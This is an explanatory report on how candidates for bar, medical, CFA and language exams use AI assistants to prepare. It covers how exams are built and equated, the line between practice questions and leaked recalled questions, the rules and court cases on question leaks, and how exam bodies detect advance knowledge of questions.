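# AI help with preparing for professional licensing and certification exams

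## What these exams test and how candidates prepare

A licensing exam is one that the law requires a person to pass before practising an occupation. Lawyers, doctors, nurses and accountants in the United States all take one. A certification exam leads to a credential that employers or clients value but the law does not usually require. *A Psychometrician's Guide to Smart Test Development*, from the testing company Kryterion, draws the same distinction. Language tests such as IELTS and TOEFL are neither, though a licensing authority may ask for one. Candidates for all of these exams study largely by answering practice questions, and many now also study with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT.

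### The exams and who relies on them

The bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, is being replaced. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, develops exam content for 54 of the 56 US jurisdictions, but the highest court in each jurisdiction decides who may practise there (NCBE, 2026). In July 2026 ten jurisdictions gave the first NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people finished it, while another 647 in Washington State could not sit it because of a fault at the venue. NCBE expects 52 jurisdictions to have adopted it by July 2028. The new exam covers eight areas of law, including contracts and evidence, and seven skills, such as legal research, negotiation and advising clients. The journalist Karen Sloan reported that it lasts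 nine hours, compared with twelve for the old exam.

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three Steps. According to USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025), Step 1 tests the basic sciences with about 280 multiple-choice questions in a day, and Step 2 tests clinical knowledge with about 318. Step 3 takes two days and adds 13 or 14 computer simulations of patients. State medical boards use the results when they decide whom to license. The directors of hospital residency programmes, in which new doctors train, also relied heavily on the three-digit Step 1 score until January 2022, when Step 1 became pass/fail. State boards of accountancy likewise use CPA exam results when they decide which accountants to license.

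The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a series of three exams for people who work in investment, is an example of certification. An analyst can generally work without the charter, but employers and clients treat it as evidence of knowledge. In February 2026, 24,006 candidates took the first-level exam and 45 per cent passed, compared with a ten-year average of 40 per cent (CFA Institute, 2026).

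IELTS and TOEFL test reading, listening, writing and speaking in English. Neither has a fixed passing score. Universities, immigration authorities and some professional regulators set their own minimums, so a nurse who trained abroad may need both a language score and a pass on a licensing exam.

### A sample from a body of knowledge

No exam covers everything a lawyer or doctor ought to know. *Item Writing and Exam Assembly in Credentialing*, from PSI, another testing company, gives practical reasons for this, including fatigue, and concludes that an exam has to be a representative subset of its field. USMLE also tells candidates that no single exam includes all the topics on its outline. A score is therefore an estimate of what a candidate knows, based on a sample of the field, much as an opinion poll estimates public opinion from a sample of people.

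If a field has 5,000 things worth knowing and a candidate knows 60 per cent of them, an examiner who picks 200 at random can expect about 120 right answers, leaving lucky guesses aside. Chance will typically move the score by three or four percentage points, since the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035. With only eight questions, the same formula gives about 17 points, which would make the exam close to useless as a measure of what the candidate knows.

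Real exams show the same pattern. Reliability, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, indicates how consistent candidates' results would be if the examiners used different questions. *The Bar Examiner*, NCBE's magazine, reports a reliability of 0.92 for the 190 multiple-choice questions on the older bar exam, and warns that the figure for the written part, which has only eight scores per candidate, is much lower.

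Now suppose the candidate saw 50 of the 200 questions the week before and learned the answers. She would have known 30 of them anyway, so her expected score rises from 120 to 140, a gain of ten percentage points. But her knowledge of the field has grown by only 20 things in 5,000, or less than half a percentage point. The extra marks don't measure her knowledge of the 4,800 things the exam left out, which are most of what a client or patient will need. Test researchers call this kind of advance knowledge "item preknowledge."

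Exam bodies keep their questions secret partly because some candidates memorise them to share with others. The Bar Examiner's *Test and Information Security* calls this "item harvesting".

### How an exam body builds a test

The topics on these exams are public. An exam body normally starts by finding out what newcomers to the occupation do at work. NCBE, for example, ran a nationwide study of lawyers in their first three years of practice. The body uses the findings to write a blueprint, the published outline of the topics an exam covers and their weights. Candidates should study the blueprint closely. It also makes the exam fairer than a purely random draw of questions would, because candidates who take different versions still answer similar proportions of questions on each topic.

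Exam bodies draw questions from a secret pool and vet each one before adding it. Several hundred volunteer educators and clinicians, with a few members of the public, write and review USMLE material, and at least two committees examine each question. Exam bodies then commonly pretest new questions by placing them, unscored, among the scored ones to see how real candidates do. Pretesting weeds out questions that are too easy or too hard, or that have more than one defensible answer, according to The Bar Examiner's *Bar Exam Q&A*.

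The usual estimate of the cost of writing an exam question is $1,500 to $2,500, a figure from Rudner that *Automated Item Generation* cites. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* gives the same range and adds that one good medical question may take around 24 hours to produce. The identical numbers suggest that both papers rely on a single estimate, so they should be treated with some caution. But National Academies' *Item Development* reports a similar cost for the national test of American schoolchildren, $1,000 to $2,500 for a question with fixed answer choices, and $6,000 to $20,000 for a task built around a scenario. At Rudner's prices, 280 new questions for one version of Step 1 would cost between $420,000 and $700,000.

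AI may reduce the cost of developing exams. Oranje (2023), who headed NCBE's assessment programmes, expected AI models to help draft exam tasks and to produce supporting materials quickly and cheaply. But drafting is only part of the cost, and Oranje still wanted people involved at the critical points.

Exam bodies reuse questions, within limits. *Equating the MBE* (2015) reports that examiners for the multiple-choice part of the old bar exam waited a few sittings before reusing a question and dropped it permanently after a few uses.

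Questions are reused partly because of money and partly because of the pass mark, the score that separates passing from failing. One common way to set the pass mark is to ask a panel of practitioners how likely a barely competent newcomer would be to answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of their estimates, so if the estimates average 0.65 over 200 questions, the mark is 130. For the NextGen exam, NCBE publishes a recommended range and lets each jurisdiction choose its own pass mark. NCBE's *Chart 17* shows that Colorado will accept a score of 620 or higher from a candidate who sat the exam elsewhere, while the District of Columbia will accept 616.

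No two versions of an exam are equally hard, so exams with a fixed pass mark need equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions comparable. One standard form of equating uses repeated questions. Suppose that 40 questions on the autumn version also appeared in the spring, and both groups of candidates average 28 out of 40 on them. The two groups look about equally able, but the autumn group averages five marks fewer on the rest of the exam. If the groups are equally able, the other autumn questions must be harder, so the statisticians add roughly five marks to the autumn scores. (Real equating models are more elaborate but follow the same logic.) An exam body that published every question after every sitting would lose this link between versions. The method also assumes that the repeated questions were as new to the autumn candidates as to the spring ones.

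Essays don't fit this scheme because there are too few of them and they are too memorable. The Bar Examiner notes that anyone who had seen an essay question at an earlier sitting would very likely have an unfair advantage if it came up again. Most bar jurisdictions instead scale the written part by converting essay marks to the scale of the same group's multiple-choice scores.

### Ordinary preparation

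Most candidates start with materials from the exam body. USMLE offers more than 100 free sample questions for each Step and, for a fee, a practice exam at a real test centre. NCBE sells study aids for the bar exam, and CFA candidates get mock exams as part of the programme. These materials are useful for learning the format, but they are a limited guide to the whole exam. In a statement about ChatGPT, USMLE (2023) noted that its free practice questions do not represent the exam's full depth and breadth.

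So candidates turn to commercial question banks, which are collections of practice questions sold or given to candidates. (People in testing sometimes also call the secure pool a question bank, but it is separate.) These products dominate in medicine. *Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Prasad, Perez and Carnevale, 2025) found that four successive classes at a Florida medical school all used a bank called UWorld more than any other resource. Most students in the two classes that took Step 1 as pass/fail reported studying six to ten hours a day during the weeks the school set aside for preparation.

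British medical students seem to prepare in much the same way. Since 2024/25, they have had to pass a national exam in their final year, the UK Medical Licensing Assessment. In *Examining Learning Resources Used by Year 5 Medical Students for UKMLA Preparation*, Sadiq, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2026) surveyed one school's final-year class in April 2025, just after the written paper, and 31 of the 64 students replied. All 31 had used a question bank called PassMedicine, and 28 said they used it "all the time". Nearly all had also worked through practice papers from the Medical Schools Council, 23 used the flashcard program Anki, and 11 revised from a classmate's notes. On average, they spent about 80 per cent of their preparation time on materials from outside the school.

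In *The Correlation Between International Medical Graduates' Self-Study Habits*, 51 people reported how many practice questions they had completed before Step 1. The most common answer was 4,000, roughly fourteen times the number of questions on the exam, and all but one person reported 2,000 or more.

Preparation materials vary widely in price. For the NCLEX, the American nursing exam, *NCLEX Exam Cost* lists courses at $100 to $1,000, depending on whether they include live teaching, and online review subscriptions at $30 to $250 a month. These figures are rough because they come from a consumer guide on a tutoring website. Some schools pay for their students' materials, as the school in the British survey did for PassMedicine, but many leave students to buy their own, and not everyone can afford to.

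### What candidates ask of AI assistants

Candidates most often ask AI tools to explain something. One of the British students described putting PassMedicine questions they had got wrong into ChatGPT and asking why the correct answer was right, or asking it to teach the topic at the level of a final-year student. Of the 31 students in that survey, 22 had used an AI tool to explain medical concepts and 17 to make memory aids.

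Twelve had asked for new practice questions. That use also came up in *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* (Alazzawi and Lam, 2026), based on interviews with 15 students who all used ChatGPT frequently. A candidate who has exhausted a question bank, or who keeps failing on one topic, can ask for twenty more questions on kidney disease or the hearsay rule and get them in seconds.

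A bar or IELTS candidate can write a timed essay, paste it into an AI assistant along with the marking criteria, and ask for a grade and a list of weaknesses. Candidates for any exam can give the assistant the exam blueprint, their exam date and some practice scores, and ask for a week-by-week study plan. An assistant that handles voice can play the examiner in a mock IELTS interview, ask follow-up questions, and then comment on grammar and fluency. Medical students preparing for a clinical skills exam have the assistant play a patient.

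It is harder to tell how many candidates do any of this. In the British survey, 21 of the 31 students (68 per cent) had used ChatGPT to prepare for the written paper. This is the most relevant figure because it concerns a licensing exam, but it comes from a single small class. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 177 students at 14 American medical schools in late 2024. Of these, 157 (88.7 per cent) had used ChatGPT, 96 of them to prepare for exams or quizzes. However, the response rate was only about 2 per cent, and students who like ChatGPT may well have been more likely to respond.

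Surveys show more clearly that ChatGPT use is growing than how common it is. *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany* found that 76.2 per cent of its respondents had used ChatGPT for their studies, particularly during exam periods, compared with 38.8 per cent in a survey of Germany, Austria and Switzerland published in 2024. All of these figures are for medical students. Bar, accounting and language candidates have the same tools, but their habits could be quite different.

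## Practice, retired, recalled and live questions

A question that a candidate pastes into ChatGPT for an explanation may have come from a commercial question bank or from someone who sat the exam last week. The text can look identical, so the candidate has to find out where the question came from to tell whether it is legitimate practice material or leaked.

### One question, four possible origins

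Here is an invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam:

> A 61-year-old woman started a new tablet for high blood pressure three weeks ago. This morning she woke with swollen lips and a swollen tongue, but no rash or itching. Which drug is the most likely cause? (A) Amlodipine (B) Hydrochlorothiazide (C) Lisinopril (D) Metoprolol

The answer is C. Lisinopril belongs to a class of blood-pressure drugs that sometimes cause this kind of swelling.

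A practice question is one that someone wrote or released for study, such as a question a tutor wrote for a study book. A retired question is one that an exam body used and then withdrew, whether or not the body ever released it. A live question is still in the secure pool, where future candidates may meet it. A recalled question is a copy of a live question that someone wrote down from memory after sitting the exam. Candidates call collections of these copies "recalls" or "braindumps".

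The wording could be identical in all four cases. A pharmacology teacher who had never seen the exam might also write nearly the same question, because the drug reaction is standard textbook material. So neither a candidate nor an AI assistant can classify a question just by reading it.

A retired question also becomes a practice question when an exam body releases it. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which own the USMLE, regularly release retired questions. According to their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2009), their practice tests contained hundreds of questions that earlier candidates had faced in the real exam. In a copyright case over bar questions, a federal judge noted that NCBE had likewise released about 1,100 retired questions, which anyone could license for a fee (Fullam (2006), in *National Conference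 of Bar Examiners v. Multistate Legal Studies, Inc*).

But an old question may still be in use. About 60 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on each bar exam had appeared before, and one tort law question appeared on four exams between 1992 and 2003. A copy of that question written down in 1992 could still have given a candidate an unfair advantage eleven years later. An exam body may also retire a question the week after someone recalls it. The copy then no longer gives anyone an advantage, but nobody outside the exam body would know.

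### What exam bodies forbid

USMLE (2025) defines "irregular behavior" very broadly, as any action by candidates "or others" that could compromise the exam's validity, integrity or security. Its examples include seeking or having unauthorised access to exam materials, reproducing content by any means, and discussing content on "any website, app, or other location". Asking someone else to disclose content also counts.

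USMLE can cancel a score, bar the candidate from future exams and put a permanent note on their transcript. It may also tell medical schools, residency directors and employers. If staff have direct evidence, such as a video, they decide the case themselves and the candidate can't appeal. Otherwise a committee decides whether a breach is more likely than not, and it can consider statistical analysis. The candidate may send a written explanation but can't appear in person. An appeal has to identify a procedure that the committee failed to follow, so arguing that it got the facts wrong isn't enough.

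USMLE enforces these rules. In 2025 the committee considered cases of people who had sought or obtained exam content or had discussed specific questions with other candidates, including online. USMLE (2026) announced in January that the sanctions across all the committee's recent cases included bars of up to five years.

People who break the rules may not think they are cheating. *Sharing or Discussion of USMLE Content Constitutes Irregular Behavior* includes a letter from a graduate of a Caribbean medical school. It was published by ECFMG, which certifies graduates of foreign medical schools for training in the United States. After taking Step 1, the graduate worked through a study book and noted every topic and question that came to mind, to help friends who had yet to take the exam. The USMLE program banned the graduate for two years and added a permanent note to their transcript.

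The bar examiners concentrate more on disclosure. NCBE's copyright notice for the multiple-choice part of the older bar exam, reprinted in Hill (2018), prohibits candidates from disclosing questions or answers "to any party" by any means. A candidate who does so may lose a score or fail the character and fitness check that lawyers must pass before admission. Hill, then NCBE's incoming director of test security, also describes a web-crawling service that NCBE hires before and after each exam. It looks for candidates who move from general discussion of the exam to re-creating questions, which suggests that NCBE tolerated general discussion, at least in 2018.

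Technology companies set similar terms for their certification exams. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, runs exams for people at its partner firms. Its *Certification policies* forbid candidates to copy, share or discuss the questions, even in a study group or online forum. Candidates can report a question they think is faulty to Pearson, which delivers the exams, and Anthropic promises not to penalize them for doing so.

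The CPA exam, the CFA programme and language tests each have their own terms, which candidates agree to and should read before discussing the exam with anyone. As the medical and bar rules show, one body may punish candidates for a conversation that another would tolerate.

A candidate can also receive leaked material by accident. Suppose a friend sends her a file called "cardiology practice", and ten of its questions were recalled from last month's Step 1. USMLE's example about possessing unauthorised access makes no exception for people who didn't know, so read literally it could apply to her, although a committee that believed her might well not penalise her. NCBE's notice is about disclosure, so it doesn't obviously forbid her to read a similar file of bar questions. It would forbid her to forward that file, because Hill treats any disclosure as a violation, "whether done innocently or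 knowingly".

A candidate who avoids a penalty may still lose her score. USMLE has a separate procedure for scores of doubtful validity, based on whether they reflect what the candidate knows. In 2024, examinees from Nepal asked a court to restore scores that NBME had invalidated. NBME argued that the scores might reflect earlier access to secure content instead of medical knowledge, and the judge declined to overturn its decision, according to MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*. Invalidation is harsh on a candidate who didn't know the questions were leaked, but state boards use the score to judge a doctor's knowledge, and leaked questions make it less reliable for that purpose whether or not she knew.

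### Typing a remembered question into a chatbot

After an exam, many candidates still wonder about a question they found hard, and they can easily ask an AI assistant about it. OffSec, which certifies computer security specialists, gives the clearest statement on whether this counts as disclosure. It bans chatbots during all but one of its exams, partly because using one "counts as sharing exam information with a third-party".

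OffSec wrote that rule for people who want help while the exam is under way, so it doesn't settle what they may do afterwards. Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on timing. The company that runs the chatbot receives the question whether the candidate types it during the exam or the next morning. (OffSec does allow chatbots in its OSEE exam, so it evidently accepts the disclosure there.)

The medical and bar examiners' rules are worded broadly enough to include chatbots, though they don't name them. USMLE forbids candidates to discuss exam content on websites or apps, and ChatGPT is both. NCBE's phrase "any party" would naturally include the company behind a chatbot. Anthropic's summary of its policies mentions study groups and forums but not chatbots, although its ban on sharing questions "in any form" seems to cover them.

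A candidate might object that typing a question into a chatbot is more like writing in a diary than posting on Reddit, because no other candidate will read it. The objection has some merit, since the immediate harm is much smaller than from a public post, even though AI companies often store conversations and some use them to train models.

But USMLE doesn't allow the diary entry either. In their complaint, NBME and the Federation of State Medical Boards quote the rules candidates accepted in 2009, which forbade them to reproduce exam materials "through memorization or any other means". The current rules also prohibit unauthorised reproduction, whether or not the candidate shares the copy. So a candidate who reconstructs a question breaks the rules before the chatbot company receives it.

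As worded, the USMLE rules prohibit typing a remembered live question into a chatbot, and NCBE's rules probably do too. It is unclear whether either body would pursue a single private query, which it would first have to discover. The candidate can avoid the problem by asking about the subject instead. For example, a candidate who asks "Which blood-pressure drugs can make the tongue swell, and why?" can learn the same material without reproducing the patient or the answer choices.

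### What the courts have decided

Exam bodies have mostly relied on copyright when they sue. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts or ideas. In an exam question, the expression can include the wording, the invented facts and the choice of wrong answers, while the point the question tests is an idea. Anyone may teach that lisinopril can cause swelling of the tongue, but someone who copies the 61-year-old woman and her four possible drugs may infringe copyright.

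Some lawyers doubt that exam questions deserve this protection. IP Mall's *Exams©* is highly sceptical, arguing that the function of exam questions is not to convey information, but it acknowledges that opinions from three federal appeals courts support protecting them.

A federal trial court in Pennsylvania applied it in detail in 2006, when NCBE sued PMBR, a bar review course. PMBR taught more than 40,000 people in 2004, nearly 60 per cent of those who took the multiple-choice exam. Its employees took the exam almost every time it was given and made notes afterwards. Robert Feinberg, one of the founders, had taken it more than 20 times. In February 2003 he took it in Alaska, then the only jurisdiction that allowed scratch paper, and a proctor caught him leaving with notes on particular questions. NCBE checked PMBR's practice exams against its own database and sued.

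The judge, Fullam, compared 113 pairs of questions and found that PMBR had copied NCBE's question in nearly all of them. In one pair, PMBR had changed NCBE's "widgets" to "gidgets". Another NCBE question involved an invented law called the Federal Deficit Eradication Act, which taxed states on interest above 5 per cent. PMBR's version used the same law and had four nearly identical answers in the same order, but it marked the wrong answer as correct.

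Fullam held that PMBR was free to teach the legal principles on the exam, but not to copy NCBE's combinations of facts, prompts and answer choices. The three-day course that included the copied questions had brought in $35.7 million, and he attributed a third of that to the copying. He added $59,000 for an exam that NCBE had to reprint, which brought the judgment to $11,961,787. He refused to add lost licence fees, because NCBE could never have licensed live questions without undermining the exam. He also barred PMBR's owners and employees from sitting the exam again unless they were seeking admission to practise in the jurisdiction where they sat it.

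The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in general adult medicine, brought a similar case against Arora Board Review. In May 2009 it sent an employee to a six-day Arora course that about 350 candidates attended. According to Courthouse News, ABIM alleged that Rajender Arora, who ran the course, repeatedly boasted that his practice questions were real ones he had obtained from examinees. It also accused him of taking roughly 1,000 questions. ABIM (2010) reported that US Marshals and ABIM staff had seized materials from his home under a court order in December 2009, and announced claims for copyright infringement and theft of trade secrets.

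The case ended in a settlement, so the court never ruled on whether the questions infringed. Arora agreed to pay damages and never to offer a live preparation course again. A permanent injunction also barred him from encouraging others to collect or share exam content. ABIM complained that the damages were far less than the cost of replacing the compromised questions.

ABIM was much less successful against one of Arora's customers, Jaime Salas Rushford. He took the course in May 2009 and emailed notes to Arora in August, before his own exam. A colleague, Geraldine Luna, testified that some of the notes recorded what she had told him by phone after sitting the exam that day. Salas Rushford disputed this and suggested those notes came from review sources. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2024) ruled in his favour, and an appeals court agreed in January 2026.

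ABIM's surviving claims concerned 46 questions covered by its copyright registrations for the 2007 and 2008 exams. The pool for 2009 apparently held thousands of questions, of which each candidate saw a few hundred at most, and ABIM never produced a copy of Luna's exam. Writing for the court in *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jaime Salas Rushford, M.D.*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) concluded that ABIM hadn't shown enough reason to think any of the 46 had appeared on Luna's exam. ABIM's expert had matched the notes to particular questions, but the court refused to treat similarity as proof of access. The decision doesn't bind later courts.

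One of the three judges, Patty Shwartz, disagreed about access but would still have ruled for Salas Rushford. She thought the notes were not substantially similar to ABIM's questions because they were not written as multiple-choice questions. If other courts accept that argument, copyright will be a poor defence against a common kind of leak. A candidate who jots down "ACE inhibitor, swollen tongue, no rash" for a friend reveals most of what makes the invented question useful while copying almost none of its wording.

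The medical examiners' complaint against Optima University, a commercial USMLE course rather than a university, describes a cruder operation. In 2007 NBME noticed odd results from test centres in Bucharest and Budapest, where some people seemed to be sitting the exam only to see the questions. NBME and the Federation of State Medical Boards said that videos NBME obtained of the sessions showed an examinee capturing questions from his screen. He had taken USMLE exams at least six times and failed each time with an abnormally low score. Several of his applications gave addresses associated with Optima's owner. Optima charged up to $6,950 for a course and claimed a pass rate above 98 per cent.

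These are allegations by the plaintiffs, who sought damages and an injunction. In the summer of 2008, before the lawsuit began, the exam's owners started challenging the scores of people who had used Optima's course. They let most of those who lost a score retake the exam, ask for a hearing, or both, according to The Health Law Firm's *Invalidation of USMLE Step 1 and Step 2 Scores* (2010).

The complaint also accused Optima of copying questions that the exam's owners had already released for practice. Copyright infringement and breaches of exam security are separate problems. Selling unauthorised copies of released questions can infringe copyright without giving anyone advance knowledge of the exam. A candidate who tells a friend the topic of a live question may break a confidentiality rule, even if they infringe no copyright.

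Prosecutors in Florida instead used criminal law against Kathleen and Jeremy Jasper, who owned a company called NavaEd. It prepared people for the exams the state requires for certification as a teacher or school leader, which count as licensing exams in this report. The Jaspers had already passed, but they sat the exams again and again to memorise questions. When the state barred them, they sent employees and contractors. NavaEd then printed the questions in its study guides, word for word or nearly so.

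Candidates for these exams had to accept a non-disclosure agreement when they registered. Prosecutors argued that anyone who accepted it while planning to steal questions had committed wire fraud, and they charged the Jaspers with 108 counts of it, as well as racketeering conspiracy and theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment Disrupts Racketeering, Fraud Scheme* (2020). The couple pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the department's *Owners of Florida Teacher Certification Exam Preparation Company Pled Guilty* (2021), so the wire fraud theory was never tested at trial.

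In January 2022 the court sentenced Kathleen Jasper to ten months in prison and Jeremy Jasper to four, each with six months of home confinement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners Of Florida Teacher Certification Preparation Company Sentenced To Federal Prison* reports that they also had to pay the state about $135,000 in restitution and forfeit $690,879.96 and the company's website. The case is much more extreme than a student telling a friend about one hard question, because the Jaspers ran a business on stolen questions for years and recruited other people to help.

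### Harder cases

Telling a friend that "the exam had a lot on trusts" doesn't pass on a recalled question, because the friend can't reconstruct any question from it, and copyright doesn't protect a topic. The remark may not help the friend much, since the blueprint is public and the next version will contain different questions. NCBE searches for people who go beyond general terms, which suggests that it would leave such a remark alone. USMLE candidates have more reason to be careful, because the rules forbid them to discuss "examination content" and the graduate who received a two-year ban had noted topics as well as questions. It isn't clear how much the topics contributed to that penalty.

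A paraphrase is more serious when it keeps the point of a live question. In one NCBE question, a waiter overhears false statements about a company, buys its stock and loses his money. PMBR made the speaker a swindler running a Ponzi scheme, but kept the waiter, his investment and the issue of whether he can sue. Fullam found that PMBR had clearly copied the question, despite the new details. A candidate who had learned PMBR's version would also know how to answer NCBE's. The paraphrase is still a recalled question because its author started from a live one.

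Another writer could start from a textbook and independently invent a bystander who relies on a lie he was never meant to hear. That would be a practice question, even if it resembled NCBE's. AI models can now produce such lookalikes in large numbers, which raises separate problems. Copyright doesn't prevent a tutor from removing the story and teaching only the rule about bystanders. But if the tutor chose the rule because a candidate had described last month's question, the lesson still uses leaked information, though it reveals less than a full copy would.

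Candidates for language tests such as TOEFL and the Pearson Test of English (PTE) can find online lists of "repeated questions", which supposedly came up in recent tests and will come up again. These are recalled questions if that description is true, and mislabelled practice material if it is not. The lists can be hard to check, and a single list may mix both kinds with samples that the test's owner released. Many speaking and writing prompts are short enough to memorize word for word, and copyright may offer little protection for a single sentence.

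The label is still useful evidence of what the seller claims to be selling. PMBR made a similar pitch to law students. In one brochure it dismissed officially released questions, saying they would never appear on the exam again, and its advertisements quoted former students who had recognised question after question. For a candidate who wants to stay within the rules, a promise of repeated questions is a reason to avoid the product.

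People who have sat an exam can legitimately write practice questions for it. A practising lawyer or doctor will normally have taken their profession's exam, and that experience helps them write good practice questions. A question bank becomes suspect when its authors work from notes about particular questions, or keep sitting an exam they don't need to pass. Hill calls people who take the bar exam many times, often in several jurisdictions, "frequent flyers", and suspects that some do so only to collect questions.

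An honest author who drafts a question from a textbook or a published case can use dated drafts and sources to show where it came from. PMBR had kept no such records. During the lawsuit it produced binders of possible sources, which Fullam dismissed as an attempt to justify the questions after the fact. He also noted that PMBR wrote no new questions for its practice exam for 18 months after it agreed to stop sitting the exam while the case was pending.

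## What leaked questions do to a pass mark

A few leaked questions can turn a likely fail into a likely pass. The candidate in the earlier example knows 60 per cent of the material and can expect to score 120 on a 200-question exam. Luck typically moves her score by about seven marks in either direction, so if the pass mark is 130, she has only an 8 or 9 per cent chance of reaching it.

If she has seen 20 of the questions in advance and answers them all correctly, she can expect 108 marks from the other 180, for a total of 128. Her chance of passing is then about 41 per cent. With 40 leaked questions, her expected score is 136 and her chance of passing rises to about 85 per cent. Without a leak, she would need to know 68 per cent of the material to expect 136.

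### Who gains from a leak

If a share k of the exam has leaked to a candidate and she knows a share p of the material, she can expect to answer a share k + (1 − k)p of the questions correctly. Her expected score reaches the pass mark, a share c of the questions, when k equals (c − p)/(1 − p). In the example, that is (0.65 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 12.5 per cent of the exam, so 25 leaked questions give her roughly even odds of passing.

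The same leak is worth very different amounts to different people. These are the chances of passing for four candidates:

| Share of material known | No leak | 20 questions leaked | 40 questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 55% | 0.3% | 6% | 41% |
| 60% | 8–9% | 41% | 85% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A candidate who knows 70 per cent of the material hardly needs the leak, while one who knows half would need 60 leaked questions to expect a pass. Most of the benefit goes to candidates a little below the pass mark, whom the exam is meant to fail.

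The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the others. In practice, answers are related, because someone who never learned kidney disease will miss several questions together. This makes scores more variable. If the typical swing were ten marks instead of seven, our candidate would pass about 17 per cent of the time with no leak and about 74 per cent of the time with 40 leaked questions. The leak would still have a large effect, though a smaller one than in the original calculation.

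It also assumes perfect recall, which is unrealistic. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) fitted a statistical model to real test data in which the testing programme had labelled the compromised questions. Under the model, a cheater's odds of answering a compromised question correctly were about 2.4 times those of a non-cheater of equal ability. That would raise a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 79 per cent. The estimate is only as good as the model, as the paper notes, but it is a more plausible starting point than 100 per cent.

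Suppose the candidate gets 80 per cent of the 40 leaked questions right. She can expect 32 marks from those and 96 from the rest, or 128 in total, and her chance of passing is about 41 per cent. This raises her expected score about as much as remembering 20 leaked answers perfectly. If the leaked answers are so unreliable that she gets only half of those questions right, her expected score falls to 116 and her chance of passing to about 3 per cent, and she would have done better to rely on her own knowledge.

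But leaks can be much larger than 40 questions in 200. In the same dataset, the testing programme considered 37.6 per cent of its questions compromised. On our exam that would be 75 questions, and the candidate would pass about three times in four, even with the imperfect recall the model implies.

### The effect on other candidates

A leak can also change the scores of people who never saw it, because equating relies on the repeated questions being equally new to both groups. Suppose the spring and autumn groups are equally able and their versions of the exam are equally hard. The versions share 40 questions, on which the spring group averages 28 correct. One autumn candidate in ten has seen all 40 and answers them perfectly, while the others still average 28. The autumn group's average on the shared questions rises to 29.2.

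The statisticians can't tell that questions have leaked, so when the autumn group does three percentage points better on the shared questions but no better on the other 160, they conclude that those 160 must have been harder. To compensate, they add nearly five marks to every autumn score. An honest candidate who deserved 126 now passes, although someone with the same knowledge failed in the spring. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, by Jurich, DeMars and Goodman, found in a simulation that cheating raised the equated scores of the whole group that took the compromised version.

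The error can also hurt honest candidates. If a question leaks while the exam body is still pretesting it, the question will look easier than it is. Later candidates who haven't seen it will miss it more often than the exam body expects. If the exam body uses that question for equating, it may underestimate how able those candidates are and give them lower scores than they deserve.

Replacing 40 leaked questions would also cost the exam body $60,000 to $100,000 at Rudner's prices, and it would have to pretest the new questions before relying on them.

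Exams that run all year are particularly vulnerable to leaks. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* explains that people who sit early in a testing window can pass questions to later candidates, in person or on social media. An exam body can limit the damage by capping how often it uses each question, for example by showing it to no more than 20 per cent of candidates. But a lower cap requires a larger secure pool, so the exam body has to write more questions.

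### How exam bodies detect advance knowledge

Someone who recognises a question doesn't need to read it carefully. If most candidates spend 80 seconds on a long patient history and one picks the right answer in 12, she may have seen the question before. (A fast wrong answer looks more like a guess.) But she may instead have seen a very similar one in a question bank the previous week, so investigators need a run of fast, correct answers before they have much evidence that she saw leaked questions.

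Shared wrong answers can be more revealing than shared right ones. Two good candidates will agree on most questions because both are right. But suppose two people miss the same 20 questions, each of which has three equally tempting wrong options. By chance, they would choose the same wrong option on about seven. Matching on 18 would suggest a common source, such as a recall file with errors in its answers. Analysts also have to allow for the fact that one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and that classmates may have learned the same mistake from a teacher.

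An exam body can also compare a candidate's results on old questions, which may have leaked, with her results on new ones. If she gets 85 of 100 old questions right but only 60 of 100 equally hard new ones, fewer than one honest candidate in 20,000 would show a gap that large by chance. This comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. An honest candidate could easily show a gap if her school taught the topics in the old questions more thoroughly than those in the new ones.

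Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016), in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, looked for fast, correct answers in two large licensing exams. They used results from soon after each exam's questions came into use to estimate how long candidates should take, then checked a later group who might have seen leaked questions. In the first exam, 2 of 111 questions may have leaked, and 2 of 1,172 candidates showed some signs of having known several questions in advance. In the second exam, which adapts the questions to each candidate's ability, they found no sign of leaks.

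Those numbers are reassuringly small, but it is hard to say what they mean for the two candidates. Real exam results don't come with a list of who cheated, so nobody can work out a method's false-alarm rate from them alone. A method that wrongly flagged one honest candidate in a thousand would flag about one person in a group of 1,172 even if nobody had cheated.

Researchers can measure false alarms in a simulation because they decide which questions have leaked. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) altered the results of an 80-question test as if 10 per cent of the candidates had known 11 of the questions. They looked for questions that had become easier, had become worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, or had answers that correlated more than ability could explain. Their combined measure caught all the leaked questions and correctly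 cleared 95 per cent of the other 69. The remaining 5 per cent is three or four false alarms, so about a quarter of the flagged questions would not have been leaked. An exam body can accept that error rate when the only consequence is retiring a good question.

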